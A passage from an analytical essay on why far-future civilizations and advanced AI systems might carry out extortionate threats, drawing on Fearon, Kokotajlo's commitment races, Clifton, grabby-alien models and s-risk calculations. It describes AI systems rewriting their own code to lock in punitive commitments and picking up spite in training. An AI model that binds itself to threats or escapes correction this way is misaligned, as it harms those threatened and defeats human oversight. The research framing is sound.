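B's uncertainty about A's loss makes the gamble worthwhile. If B knew that the loss was between 15 and 25 galaxies, B's best demand would be 15, which A would always accept. This better information would prevent the suffering and raise B's gain from 9.5 galaxies to 15.

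B has no reason to believe what A says about how much A cares, because every target would like B to think that it hardly cares at all. Fearon shows that if a state loses nothing by making a statement, and every state would want to make it whether or not it was true, the other side will normally ignore it. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia, but German leaders already expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg", as their foreign secretary had put it three days earlier.

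To be believed, a party has to do something it would not do if it were bluffing. States mobilize troops or stake their leaders' reputations, and Fearon notes that such steps can themselves raise the risk of war. A civilization that has bound itself to carry out a threat has the same problem proving it. If the target thinks that 6 in 10 civilizations making this kind of threat are bluffing, it is right to refuse, and the other 4 will then carry out their threats. The committed civilization could set itself apart from the bluffers by creating some suffering at the outset, in the small steps that Schelling recommends.

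Very capable AI systems may be able to prove things that governments cannot, for example by letting another system inspect their goals or a copy of themselves. Clifton describes how disclosure can then spread by a process called unraveling. Applied to threats, it would begin with the civilizations that care least about suffering, since they gain most by proving it. B would infer that the silent ones cared more than average and would demand more from them, so the least concerned of these would want to disclose too. This would continue until almost everyone had revealed how much they cared.

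Unraveling can fail if full disclosure would expose a weakness. Clifton gives the example of a party whose military strength depends on a secret technology. The two sides could avoid this problem by making copies of themselves that inspected each other and reported back only what was needed for a deal. But Clifton also suggests that there may be fundamental limits. In a complex far-future civilization, the willingness to fight might depend on so many factors that an outsider could learn it only by running simulations that required a lot of computation, and even then might not be sure that what it had seen was genuine. Private information would probably cause fewer failures between advanced AI systems than between governments, but it might still cause some.

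Private information is also a poor explanation for long conflicts. Powell, drawing on Fearon's work, notes that after a few years of fighting, both sides in a civil war usually understand each other's strength and resolve, yet wars often go on. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Similarly, uncertainty could explain why B begins to create suffering, but A's refusal and B's response would soon show each side how serious the other was. If the suffering went on for thousands of years, something else would have to explain it, such as a commitment that B could not undo.

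### Deals that nobody can guarantee

A might also refuse because it doesn't trust B to stop at 10 galaxies. Powell examines disputes in which a concession strengthens the other side and so lets it demand more, such as the one over Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. If A expects one more demand of the same size, it would lose 20 galaxies by giving in to both, as much as it would lose if it refused the first and B carried out its threat. A would then have no reason to give in, even if it were certain that B would follow through. Both would prefer that A hand over 10 galaxies once, with a guarantee that B would make no further demands, but B may have no way to give that guarantee.

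Fearon explains preventive war similarly. A state whose rival is growing stronger may attack now because the rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. He compares the related case of surprise attack to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but neither can trust the other not to shoot him in the back.

This explanation looks like the weakest of Fearon's when applied to advanced AI. Clifton mentions a "value handshake", in which two AI systems jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. If A and B could do this, B could give A its guarantee, and A would have one less reason to refuse. This assumes that the parties can inspect the successor and that neither keeps enough power to overthrow it.

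Indivisibility matters even less. Galaxies are easy to share out, and Fearon points out that parties can usually make up for an uneven division with payments or by taking turns, and that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell argues that the real difficulty with an indivisible prize is always commitment, since both sides would prefer a lottery to a war if they could trust the loser to accept the result.

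### The commitment race

The remaining problem arises because commitments are so useful. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes how parties that can bind themselves might rush to do so, with disastrous results.

1. Each party chooses only by the expected consequences and ignores how the situation came about. It will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to a credible threat itself, unless it has enough of a reputation to protect.
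2. A party that learns of the other's commitment therefore has to adapt to it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve.
3. Each party therefore wants to commit first. What counts is not the time on the clock but what each party knew when it committed, because a party that has already bound itself can no longer give way to what it learns.
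4. Waiting to learn more becomes risky, so both parties commit while they still know little about each other.
5. Sometimes both commit in ignorance of what the other has done, and their commitments turn out to be incompatible.

B commits to creating suffering if a target refuses to give in, and a target can commit to never giving in. Suppose B meets 100 civilizations like A, of which 80 make this commitment and 20 have no means of doing so. B learns of the commitment in time in 48 of the 80 cases. It leaves those 48 civilizations alone, since it would only lose galaxies by threatening them, and commits itself against the other 52, including 32 that will never give in.

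| Civilizations | Number | What happens | B's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound, and B hears in time | 48 | B makes no threat | 0 |
| Unable to bind themselves | 20 | They pay | +200 |
| Bound, but B hears too late | 32 | They refuse and B carries out the threat | −32 |

Threats may be carried out even when every party knows the odds and acts sensibly. Suppose civilization B can demand 10 galaxies from each of 100 others. If a civilization refuses and B carries out its threat, the target loses 20 galaxies and B loses one. Eighty of the civilizations have bound themselves to refuse. B detects 48 of these commitments and leaves those civilizations alone, but it cannot tell the other 32 from the 20 that will pay. It commits to threatening all 52, since 38% of them will pay and it needs only 9% to come out ahead. B gains 200 galaxies and loses 32, a net gain of 168. The civilizations that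 bind themselves are also acting sensibly. Without a commitment, each would lose 10 galaxies to B, whereas with one it has a 40% chance of losing 20, or 8 on average. No party could do better by changing its own policy, yet B carries out 32 threats.

The figures of 80 and 60% are arbitrary, but the outcome depends heavily on the second. If B always heard of commitments in time, it would threaten only the 20 civilizations that pay, and no threat would end in suffering. If it heard in time in fewer than half of cases, binding itself would leave a civilization worse off than paying, so none would do it and all 100 would pay. The suffering occurs when B hears in time often enough to make commitments worthwhile, but not always.

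In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems end up at war although neither set out to extort the other. Each thinks for a while about game theory and then modifies itself to punish anyone who tries to bully it. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than Nash's rule would give. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

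The two rules can differ widely. Suppose two parties have 100 galaxies to divide, would get nothing without a deal, and one of them has no use for more than 50. Nash's rule gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives about 33 to the party with limited needs and 67 to the other, so that each gets two-thirds of the most it could have gained. If the first party punishes anyone who demands more than 50, and the second punishes anyone who offers it less than 67, they will fight even though each follows a reasonable principle of fairness.

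Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems might not see the danger in time to choose better commitments, because the pressure to commit early works against the thinking that would reveal it. He also responds to the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society. He notes that people can't easily make lifelong commitments, whereas an AI system might do so by changing its own code. An AI system might also be harder to retaliate against, and humans do make brutal threats where no authority prevents them.

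This reasoning is based on simple games, and Kokotajlo says he is not certain that commitment races are a big problem. The first step may be the weakest, because many agents care how a situation came about. People often refuse to reward a bully even when giving in would harm them less. But if a party's resentment of bullying is strong enough to settle its response in advance, it works like a commitment and can clash with another commitment just as badly.

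### Reputation, mistakes and spite

Even if B has not bound itself to carry out a threat, it might still do so to make later targets believe its threats. Fearon notes that some scholars explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. If B plans to make the same threat to another civilization, carrying out the first threat is worthwhile for B if it makes the second target at least 9 percentage points more likely to comply. With ten later targets, an increase of less than one point each is enough.

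Targets also have an incentive to build a reputation, in their case for resisting. In Fearon's examples, Finland and the Chechens tried to show that they were hard to subjugate by fighting wars they were likely to lose against a much larger opponent. If a threatener wants to be known for always following through and its target wants to be known for never giving in, both may be right to let the threat go ahead. Greater intelligence would not remove this cause, but neither side has a reputation to build if A and B are the only civilizations within reach or if nobody else can find out what B did.

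Mistakes could also lead to a threat being carried out. Fearon excludes them because he wants to explain how fully rational states could go to war, but he finds it entirely plausible that analysts with the same information would reach different conclusions about something as complex as a war. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) lists rigid and mistaken commitments among the risks from interacting AI agents, alongside threats and extortion. Kokotajlo describes a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and remarks how badly this might have gone if she had been able to bind herself to the threat.

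A threatener may also have little reason to correct its mistakes. Suppose B believes that 15% of its targets will pay when only 5% will. It expects to gain 0.65 galaxies per threat but loses 0.45 on average. Its targets lose an average of 19.5 each, over forty times as much. A civilization with many thousands of galaxies might hardly notice a loss of 0.45, and could keep making threats for a long time before it revised its estimate.

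Finally, B might get some satisfaction from A's loss. If B valued A's loss at 2.5% of its size, it would in effect lose only half a galaxy by carrying out the threat, and it would need fewer than 5% of its targets to give in. If B valued A's loss at more than 5% of its size, the satisfaction would outweigh what B gave up, and B would want to create the suffering whether or not A refused. B would then be a sadist rather than a threatener in the sense used here.

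Clifton considers spite that strong unlikely but thinks that milder spite could make other causes of conflict worse. AI systems might acquire milder spite in training. If developers select the systems that do best relative to their opponents, a system can gain an advantage by harming the others, even if it also harms itself somewhat. Biologists have proposed similar explanations for spite in animals. The Center on Long-Term Risk points to replies from Bing's chatbot in 2023 as a sign that systems can also pick up vengefulness from human data. An unforgiving system would be dangerous even if it had no wish to harm, because it would rather keep punishing than accept a settlement it disliked.

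### Would very capable agents avoid the waste?

A sceptic can accept that all of these causes affect human states and still doubt that they would affect superintelligent parties. Carrying out a threat leaves both sides worse off than some available deal would. Agents far more intelligent than any diplomat would foresee this and have much better means of reaching and enforcing that deal.

Clifton cites mathematical results that support this objection. If two parties know everything relevant, can make their commitments conditional on each other's, and can trust a shared random process, then any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone can occur in equilibrium, meaning that neither party would gain by changing only its own strategy. DiGiovanni and Clifton showed in 2022 that an efficient equilibrium also exists when the parties have private information, as long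 as they can disclose it on condition that the other side agrees not to misuse it. These results would remove most of the obstacles to agreement that Fearon describes.

But B could use the same technology to make its threat credible. If A can inspect a successor that B has built to honour a treaty, it can also inspect one that B has built to punish a refusal. If A is still free to choose, it will give in, so the mutual transparency that the sceptic relies on would prevent suffering by making extortion succeed. A would then have a strong reason to commit to refusing before it saw B's commitment, which would start a race to commit first.

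The mathematical results also don't determine which of the efficient outcomes the parties will reach. Any payment from 0 to 20 galaxies is at least as good for both A and B as carrying out the threat. A thinks it should pay nothing, and B thinks its power to cause harm entitles it to something. Under Nash's rule, as the last section showed, A pays nothing or 9.5 galaxies depending on the baseline. Greater intelligence would help A and B see the whole range of deals, but it might not lead them to agree on one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) starts from the same problem, that agents in games like Chicken may fail to coordinate on an efficient outcome.

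Clifton therefore treats incompatible commitments as the cause of carried-out threats that better technology does not remove. However credible and transparent the parties become, each will sometimes have to commit without knowing what the other has committed to. Conditional commitments could help here too. Each party could include a clause to try a second procedure if their commitments clash, and a third if that fails. This would work only if both parties had included such clauses and their procedures were compatible.

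Clifton gives two further reasons why AI systems might fight when they are first becoming powerful. They may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another or build trustworthy successors, and a system that stopped to make itself more transparent might fall behind its rivals. Neither reason would apply to a mature civilization, but it could still be bound by commitments that its founders or their AI systems made in this early period. Clifton suggests that researchers write guidance for the people overseeing early AI systems on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage.

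Clifton writes that even if perfect commitment and disclosure technology would end some kinds of conflict, small improvements in the technology could make them worse, because greater credibility might lead parties to commit to carrying out threats more often. He says internal modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk supports this, but he gives no figures.

Suppose again that A's loss from the threatened suffering could be anything from 0 to 40 galaxies, and that B demands 10 and has bound itself to carry out the threat, but can only partly convince A of this. If A thinks there is a 25% chance that B is bound, it expects to lose at most 10 by refusing, so it never pays and B has no reason to make the threat. If B can raise A's estimate to 30%, A will pay in 17% of cases, which is enough to make the threat profitable, and B will carry it out in the other 83%. At 50%, B carries out the threat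 in half of cases, and with complete proof, in a quarter. The increase from 25% to 30% causes the most harm, because it takes B from making no threats to making threats that usually fail.

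## How interstellar distance changes bargaining

The example has so far assumed that A and B can talk at any time. But civilizations that own whole galaxies would be millions of light-years apart, so a message between them would take millions of years to arrive. Distance makes some threats harder to make and some disputes harder to settle, so it isn't obvious whether more or fewer threats would be carried out in space than on Earth.

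### How far apart the parties would be

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimated the spacing with a model of "grabby" civilizations. A grabby civilization expands in every direction at a constant speed, visibly changes the space it takes over, prevents newcomers like us from evolving there, and stops only when it meets another grabby civilization. The model is meant to explain why humanity appeared so early. Many stars will shine for trillions of years, so if their planets can support life, most civilizations should arise long after ours, unless grabby civilizations fill the universe first and leave latecomers nowhere to evolve.

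One of the model's three parameters is a power, n, which sets how steeply the chance of a civilization rises with time. If life has to get through n steps that each usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable, the chance that it has completed them all by time t grows as t<sup>n</sup>. (Human cancer, which typically needs six or seven rare mutations in one cell, follows a similar law.) When life completes the steps in time, each one tends to take about as long as the time left over at the end. Earth has about 5.4 billion habitable years in total. Life took about 0.4 billion of them to appear, which suggests 12 hard steps, and 1.1 billion remain, which suggests 4. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle estimate and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

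Another parameter sets how often grabby civilizations arise. Hanson and colleagues estimate it by assuming that today, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, is a typical date for one to begin. The last parameter is the speed of expansion, which they infer from the absence of visible aliens. Slowly expanding civilizations would appear in the sky as patches larger than the full moon. If aliens spread at close to the speed of light, however, their light would arrive only shortly before they did, and they would already occupy most places from which they could be seen. Above about three-quarters of the speed of light, a new civilization would be more likely to see no aliens than to see some. They conclude that grabby civilizations probably expand at more than half the speed of light.

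On these assumptions, grabby civilizations now control 40–50% of the universe, and each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand too, they will meet another such civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Hanson and colleagues leave open whether the two would fight or keep a peaceful border.

The 10 galaxies that B demands would be at most 0.01% of such a civilization's holdings, but the distances are enormous. At the density of galaxies that Hanson and colleagues use, a sphere containing 100,000 galaxies has a radius of about 230 million light-years, and one containing 30 million has a radius of about 1.5 billion. Even neighbouring galaxies on either side of a border would be about 8 million light-years apart on average.

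Critics have challenged the model on several grounds. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes that other researchers have forcefully challenged the idea of hard steps, and his own model leaves them out. It needs only the rate at which galaxies launch self-spreading technology, the technology's speed, and the date when launches became possible. If the technology spread at a tenth of the speed of light, about one launch per million galaxies would be enough to fill half the universe by now. Near the speed of light, one per billion would be enough. Dropping the hard steps therefore doesn't bring the neighbours much closer, because if expanders were far more common than this, there would be hardly any room left where people could have evolved.

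*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) objects that a mostly full universe with an empty patch around us fits poorly with the cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe is much the same everywhere on large scales. Astronomers could in principle settle this by searching distant galaxies, but expansion might be hard to see. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), the absence of conspicuous aliens does not rule out machines that spread quietly. Hanson and colleagues accept that if alien regions look only subtly different from empty ones, we can't learn from the sky how fast they expand.

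Expansion speed matters for bargaining because it determines how much warning the parties get. If two civilizations a billion light-years apart start expanding at the same moment, and we ignore the expansion of the universe, each frontier would see the other civilization about 330 million years before they met if both expanded at half the speed of light. At 90% of the speed of light, the warning would be about 30 million years.

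The most important dispute is whether there is anyone to meet. Tristan Cook replicated and extended the model, in work that Hanson called impressive on his blog Overcoming Bias, and found that the answer depends on how we treat our own existence as evidence. Someone who favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist should be almost certain that our descendants could meet many grabby civilizations. Someone who asks how typical we are among civilizations at our stage should be about 85% confident that they could meet none, though that would change if planets around long-lived stars turned out to be habitable. Anders Sandberg, who studies very long-range futures, likes the model but raises another puzzle in the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*. If civilizations go on to fill the universe, it is odd that we live before they do.

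### One demand and one answer

The astrophysicist Milan Ćirković argues in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that the importance of a communication delay depends on its length. Messages within the Solar System take minutes or hours, which hardly matters. Between nearby stars they take years or decades, as messages did in ancient empires. He thinks that only delays of millennia across a galaxy, or millions of years between galaxies, could have anything like the effects that pessimists about space colonization predict.

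Suppose civilizations A and B make their decisions 100 million light-years apart. B's demand takes 100 million years to reach A, and A's answer takes as long to get back. Haggling with three offers from each side would take 600 million years, about as long as there have been animals on Earth. In practice, B would send an ultimatum and A would accept or refuse it.

Interstellar distance makes a badly judged demand harder to correct. If B knows only that A's loss from the threatened suffering is somewhere between 0 and 40 galaxies, B's most profitable demand fails almost half the time, as the previous section showed. Two governments on Earth might keep talking after the refusal and agree on a smaller demand. A threatener on Earth also has to worry that its target will refuse first and negotiate afterwards, which is why Schelling advised leaving no loopholes. Distance closes this loophole for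 B, because A's new offer cannot arrive before the deadline.

B could avoid the delay by sending a delegate, an AI system with authority to make a deal. But the delegate would be working from instructions at least 100 million years old, and it would be under A's control. If A could read its code, or run copies of it and try different offers on each, A could find out the least B would accept. B would have to choose between a delegate that can compromise and one that reveals nothing about B's limits.

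Schelling's advice to carry out a threat in small steps also works badly at this distance. If B starts creating suffering when its deadline passes, A sees this 100 million years later. Even if A gives in at once, B doesn't find out for another 100 million years. The smallest step therefore lasts 200 million years, unless both sides have authorized officials near the border to settle. Even between average neighbouring galaxies, an exchange would take about 16 million years.

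According to Foresight Institute's *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, Sandberg noted in a talk that deals are harder to make when distance prevents the parties from acting at the same time. Civilization A would have to give up its galaxies and then wait to learn whether civilization B had kept its side of the bargain. Sandberg also thought that nobody would bargain over raw materials, because they wouldn't be worth shipping so far. B could still demand galaxies, which A can surrender without moving them, but B would have little use for any that were far from its own frontier. It might prefer to demand information, which travels at the speed of light.

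### Proof at a distance

A gives in only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to carry out the threat. From 100 million light-years away, A would find it hard to check whether B had built a machine to punish a refusal, or whether the machine had carried out the punishment. Computers that run suffering minds might give off the same heat as computers that forecast the weather. B could therefore claim to have carried out the threat while using its galaxy for something else.

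If A expects this, it has less reason to give in, and fewer threats are worth making. Some of the threats B claims to have carried out would also have harmed nobody. But B gains from being believed, so it might invite A to send inspectors. They would take 100 million years to arrive, and their first report another 100 million to come back, so the inspection would have to start long before the demand. B could instead build the machine close to the border, where A's nearest outposts could examine it and perhaps attack it.

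Weaker proof could increase suffering or reduce it. As the previous section showed, threats that a target only half believes fail more often than fully proven ones, and B stops making them only when A's confidence falls even lower. Distance could therefore lead to more executed threats or to none, depending on how well advanced civilizations can prove things to each other across space, which nobody knows.

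Distance also gives two parties more time to bind themselves before they know about each other, which is how commitment races go wrong. A and B could make incompatible commitments 90 million years apart, each without knowing about the other. But a civilization that doesn't expect to meet anyone for hundreds of millions of years can calmly adopt a policy of refusing threats, announce it ahead of its frontier, and send it out with its probes. Some people conjecture that parties could threaten each other without any contact, by reasoning about what the other would do.

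### Few dealings and weak reputations

A threatener that has not committed itself to carrying out a threat may still do so to convince later targets that it is serious, but only if they will hear what happened. If the threatener has a dozen neighbours hundreds of millions of light-years apart, it may have sent its demand to all of them before any of the others learns how it treated the first.

News travels slowly between stars, so the target gains less from a reputation for never giving in to threats. It therefore has less reason to accept the threatened suffering to build that reputation. Other civilizations would also struggle to punish the threatener, because they can do so only if they learn what it did and have forces nearby.

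Neighbours have time to learn how each other behaves. At 16 million years for each exchange, the nearest galaxies on either side of a border could complete about sixty in a billion years, while two capitals 500 million light-years apart could complete only one. The accelerating expansion of the universe will also eventually carry distant regions out of contact, so each such pair will have a last exchange, after which neither can reward or punish the other. A threat made in that last exchange would be credible only if B had already bound itself to carrying it out. Between distant civilizations, the threats most likely to end in suffering are therefore those that B has handed over to a machine and can no longer call off.

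### Strong defences

Mature civilizations may have roughly equal technology, because each has had a very long time to discover whatever physics allows. They may still differ in size, and in Hanson and colleagues' simulations the earliest civilizations usually become the largest. But a larger civilization could not bring most of its strength to a border, since reinforcements from its interior would take hundreds of millions of years to arrive.

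Such equality would make it hard for B to outwit or overrun A, and A could respond by threatening whatever B values. But B exploits A's concern for the suffering of strangers, which B does not share, and equality would not remove that difference.

A setting is defence-dominant if holding territory takes far fewer resources than taking it. Sandberg expects this at large scales, though not at every scale. In Earth orbit, everything is close together and moving fast, so missiles, lasers and debris are a serious danger. Someone on Mars is safer, because a missile from Earth takes months to arrive and the target can move in the meantime. Better interstellar travel could make each solar system easy to reach again, and several hostile parties would find it hard to share one. Across a galaxy, a war might take too long to arrange. On the largest scales, the expansion of the universe would eventually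 prevent a civilization from even telling its own distant members that it had declared war. Sandberg says all this is very unclear and depends partly on physics.

The summary of his talk lists further reasons to expect few wars, including flat borders and scorched-earth strategies, in which defenders destroy what an attacker has come to take. Ćirković thinks defenders would have an advantage of orders of magnitude in reconnaissance, logistics and concentrating their forces. He also argues that plunder would make no sense while billions of undefended stars remained elsewhere.

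These arguments are fairly convincing about invasion, and they also apply to most threats against A's own people and property. But B can create suffering inside its own territory without attacking A, and strong defences would even help it do so. A minds the suffering as much as losing 20 galaxies, so it might spend that much to end it by force. B would then need enough defences to make an attack use up more than 20 galaxies. The table assumes that B builds these defences only if it carries out the threat, which uses 1 galaxy, not counting the defences.

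| Cost of attack relative to defence | Galaxies B spends on defence | Total cost to B of following through | Share of targets that must pay for B to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20 | 21 | 68% |
| 10 times as high | 2 | 3 | 23% |
| 100 times as high | 0.2 | 1.2 | 11% |

If attacking took no more resources than defending, B would rarely find the threat worthwhile, because A could come to the rescue. If defenders have a hundred-to-one advantage, the prospect of a rescue makes almost no difference. In a related example from Sandberg, a civilization devoted to preventing suffering might try to take resources from a neighbour that it saw as causing pain. Strong defences would protect that neighbour too, whether or not it was causing pain.

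Defence dominance also makes extortion more attractive relative to war, because B can't take A's galaxies by force. And it stops A from deterring B with the threat of destruction, which restrained the nuclear powers during the Cold War. According to the summary of Sandberg's talk, mutually assured destruction does not work at large enough scales, presumably because no attack could reach all of a civilization that spans many galaxies.

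### Aliens and the descendants of Earth

The philosopher Émile P. Torres argued in 2018 that threats to peace would come from our own descendants. Torres expected space colonization to split humanity into many species, with their own cultures, politics and religions, that would live in constant fear of one another when not at war. Ćirković wrote his paper as a reply. He agrees that suffering risks belong in any discussion of humanity's future in space but rejects most of Torres's reasoning.

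One of his objections is that human aggression comes from natural selection, and that societies of digital minds would leave it behind. He admits that goals and ideologies could still diverge, but says it is up to Torres to show that this would lead to war. This objection is weaker against threats, because B could make them without being aggressive if it wanted galaxies and didn't care about the suffering it used to get them.

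Ćirković also argues that interstellar travel will always take so many resources that even fanatics would rarely send fleets. He expects them to spread their ideas by radio or in self-reproducing software. But they could also send threats by radio. A fleet has to carry everything it needs to win across the distance, whereas B can send a message using almost no resources and inflict the threatened suffering at home.

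While undefended stars are abundant, threats over resources should be less common, just as war is. A civilization has little reason to extort 10 galaxies from another if it can settle 10 empty ones more easily. In Hanson and colleagues' model, though, the unclaimed space eventually runs out, and from then on a civilization can grow only at the expense of others.

Torres also worried that, with so many future beings, someone would run simulations full of suffering minds. Ćirković replies that this ignores the good that simulations could do, which he thinks would outweigh the harm even on the most suffering-averse moral theories. It would not outweigh the harm on the strictest suffering-focused views. His stronger argument is that staying at home would not guarantee less suffering, because aliens might take the resources instead and treat other minds worse than we would.

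Alien civilizations would know little about each other's values at first, so they would be more likely than descendants of Earth to misjudge what the target of a threat would concede. Descendants of Earth would have records of one another's history and moral beliefs. A civilization making a threat would then know which of the others cared about suffering, and roughly how much, so it would be less likely to demand too much. Extortion between descendants of Earth might therefore succeed more often and cause less suffering, unless the targets had committed themselves to refusing.

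Ćirković considers a huge technological gap possible between humans and aliens, but highly unlikely between two groups of human descendants. Such groups would therefore have good reason to expect a stalemate if they fought. Unlike humans and aliens, they would also start out close enough to talk without long delays. Before they part, they could agree on rules, inspect one another's AI systems while this still takes only hours, and send the inspected systems out with every expedition. The systems would have to follow those rules for millions of years after anyone at home could correct them. The rules also would not bind any aliens the expeditions might meet hundreds of millions of years later.

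## How much suffering executed threats could cause

In the running example, a single executed threat would be an s-risk. B fills one galaxy with suffering, and a galaxy has billions of stars, whereas all the suffering on Earth so far has drawn on the small fraction of the Sun's light that reaches the planet. But the rest of the universe might be full of happy beings. For anyone who thinks happiness can make up for suffering, the share of space that goes to executed threats matters more than the number of galaxies.

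### The break-even share

Let f be the share of all resources that civilizations use to carry out threats, and suppose for now that everything else supports flourishing lives. Let w be the weight of suffering, meaning that a unit of resources spent on suffering counts w times as much as a unit spent on flourishing. If a future without executed threats has a value of 1, a future with them has a value of

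(1 − f) − wf,

which falls to zero when f = 1/(1 + w).

| Weight of suffering (w) | Share of resources (f) at which the future is worth nothing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

A's weight is 20, since it minds one galaxy of suffering as much as the loss of 20 galaxies. In *Better Futures*, the essay series that includes Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill (2025) considers a future in which executed threats take up 1% of resources. If good and bad weigh equally, this lowers the future's value by only 2 percentage points, one for the lost flourishing and one for the suffering. If bad weighs 100 times as much, the future's value is negative even if civilizations use the other 99% as well as they possibly could. The formula gives −0.01 in that best case.

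They probably won't. MacAskill thinks that even if humanity survives, the future will probably be less than 10% as good as it could be. If the resources not spent on threats produced only a tenth of the flourishing they could, the break-even share would fall from 50% to 9% at a weight of 1, and from 4.8% to 0.5% at a weight of 20. (This may count some of the harm twice, because the low estimate could already allow for threats.)

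If B and its 100 neighbours each own 100,000 galaxies, the low end of Hanson and colleagues' estimate, the 32 executed threats in the commitment race would fill 0.0003% of the total with suffering. Suffering would have to weigh more than 300,000 times as much as flourishing to cancel out everything else. But B could demand more than 10 galaxies. If it demanded a tenth of each neighbour's territory and scaled up its threats in proportion, each executed threat would use 1,000 galaxies. The 32 threats would then take up 0.3% of the total, and suffering would only have to weigh about 315 times as much as flourishing.

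### What bears on the weight of suffering

The weight combines a fact about minds, namely how much suffering or happiness a unit of resources can produce, with a moral judgement about how much each matters.

Evolution may have made animals' pain more intense than their pleasure, for several reasons that Brauner and Grosse-Holz credit to Carl Shulman in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. Animals escape pain as fast as they can and prolong pleasure, so painful events are shorter and have to be more intense to teach the same lesson. A deadly injury can also reduce an animal's chances of reproducing far more than any single good event can raise them. Finally, boredom and satiation limit pleasure because an animal that never tired of eating would leave fewer offspring, and there is less need for similar limits on pain.

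None of these pressures would apply to artificial minds, whose designers might be able to make pleasure as intense as pain and produce much more of either. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, that only part of that energy supports conscious experience, and that only part of that experience is at peak intensity. Minds designed purely for intense feeling could be orders of magnitude more efficient.

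Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, notes that when people consider how many days of intense pleasure they would want in return for intense pain, the pain tends to seem larger, though that may only reflect the limits of human pleasure. He also describes the idea that bad things are simpler to produce than good ones. Someone who thinks a good life needs friendship, knowledge and achievement, while a terrible one needs only pain, will expect a galaxy to yield more misery than flourishing. For that person, w is above 1 even if they give suffering no special moral priority.

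Disagreement about the moral part is much wider. In draft work that accounts for moral uncertainty, MacAskill estimates that bads should count about 4 to 10 times as much as goods, which puts the break-even share between 9% and 20%. The strictest suffering-focused views in effect give suffering infinite weight, so any executed threat makes the future worse than an empty one. Anthis thinks there is no natural unit for comparing happiness and suffering, so he defines one unit of each as equal and attributes any asymmetry to how common suffering is or how few resources it takes to produce. The choice of unit doesn't change the calculation as long as the same asymmetry isn't counted twice.

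### Whether artificial minds can suffer

Biological victims need food, space and a long time to grow, so a threat on the scale of galaxies probably requires artificial victims. There is no agreed test for whether a computer program can feel anything. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say only that digital sentience does not seem unlikely, which is a philosophical judgement and not a finding.

If artificial minds can't feel anything, a threatener would need more resources to cause the same amount of suffering, but creating happiness would also take more resources. Both terms of the formula would then shrink, and it isn't obvious which would shrink more. Doubt about whether artificial minds can feel therefore lowers the stakes of the future, both good and bad, but doesn't clearly make threats a smaller part of them.

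The target's beliefs also matter. If A thinks there is a 40% chance that B's artificial victims can suffer, the threatened loss falls from 20 to 8, which is less than the 10 galaxies B demands, so A has no reason to comply. B might do better by making minds whose suffering A is less likely to doubt. Anthis gives the example of threatening to torture many simulated copies of the target. This might also work on a target that cares nothing for strangers, though B would need enough information about the target to copy it.

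### What bears on the share of resources

Nobody can measure f until there are several space-faring civilizations to observe. Anthis suggests that terrorism and long prison sentences are threats of this kind today, but these examples don't help us estimate how much of a galaxy anyone would use to carry out a threat.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the share to be small. They accept that a world with both altruistic and indifferent agents could produce blackmail, and that blackmail could be a reason to create minds optimized for suffering. But they think such scenarios would involve few resources, because uncooperative acts are bad for everyone. Rational parties can still end up carrying out threats that are bad for everyone, however (see the section on executed threats). Even a small share could matter, since at a weight of 1,000 the break-even point is one part in a thousand.

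The threateners' own interests set a better-defined limit. A threatener that wants only to gain, and judges its chances correctly, will spend no more on carrying out threats than it receives from the targets that give in. It can't receive more than those targets own. Forethought guesses how much they might own by looking at people who value each additional galaxy as much as the last, since they are the ones who would compete for distant resources. If 1% of people are altruistic, altruists might make up something like 10% of that group.

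Suppose that compassionate civilizations own 10% of space, that threateners demand a tenth of this, and that half the targets pay. The threateners then receive 0.5% of space, so f can't be above 0.5% unless they lose overall by making threats, and f could be far smaller. In the example, the threatened suffering was as bad for A as losing twice what B demanded. If every threatener keeps to that ratio, the executed threats are as bad for the targets as losing 1% of space, however heavily the targets weigh suffering. Targets that care more about suffering can be threatened with less of it, so the threateners have to use 0.05% of space at a weight of 20 and only 0.001% at a weight of 1,000.

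I think this is the strongest reason to doubt that executed threats would ruin the future by the targets' own standards. The break-even table treats f and w as independent, but a well-informed threatener would lower one as the other rose. But there are at least three ways around the limit.

Threateners might have to threaten much more than twice what they demand. If a target thinks there is only a 5% chance that the threatener will follow through, giving in makes sense only if the threatened suffering is more than 20 times as bad as meeting the demand. Targets millions of light-years from threateners may well be that doubtful. In the case above, threatening 20 times the demand would raise the targets' loss from 1% of space to 10%.

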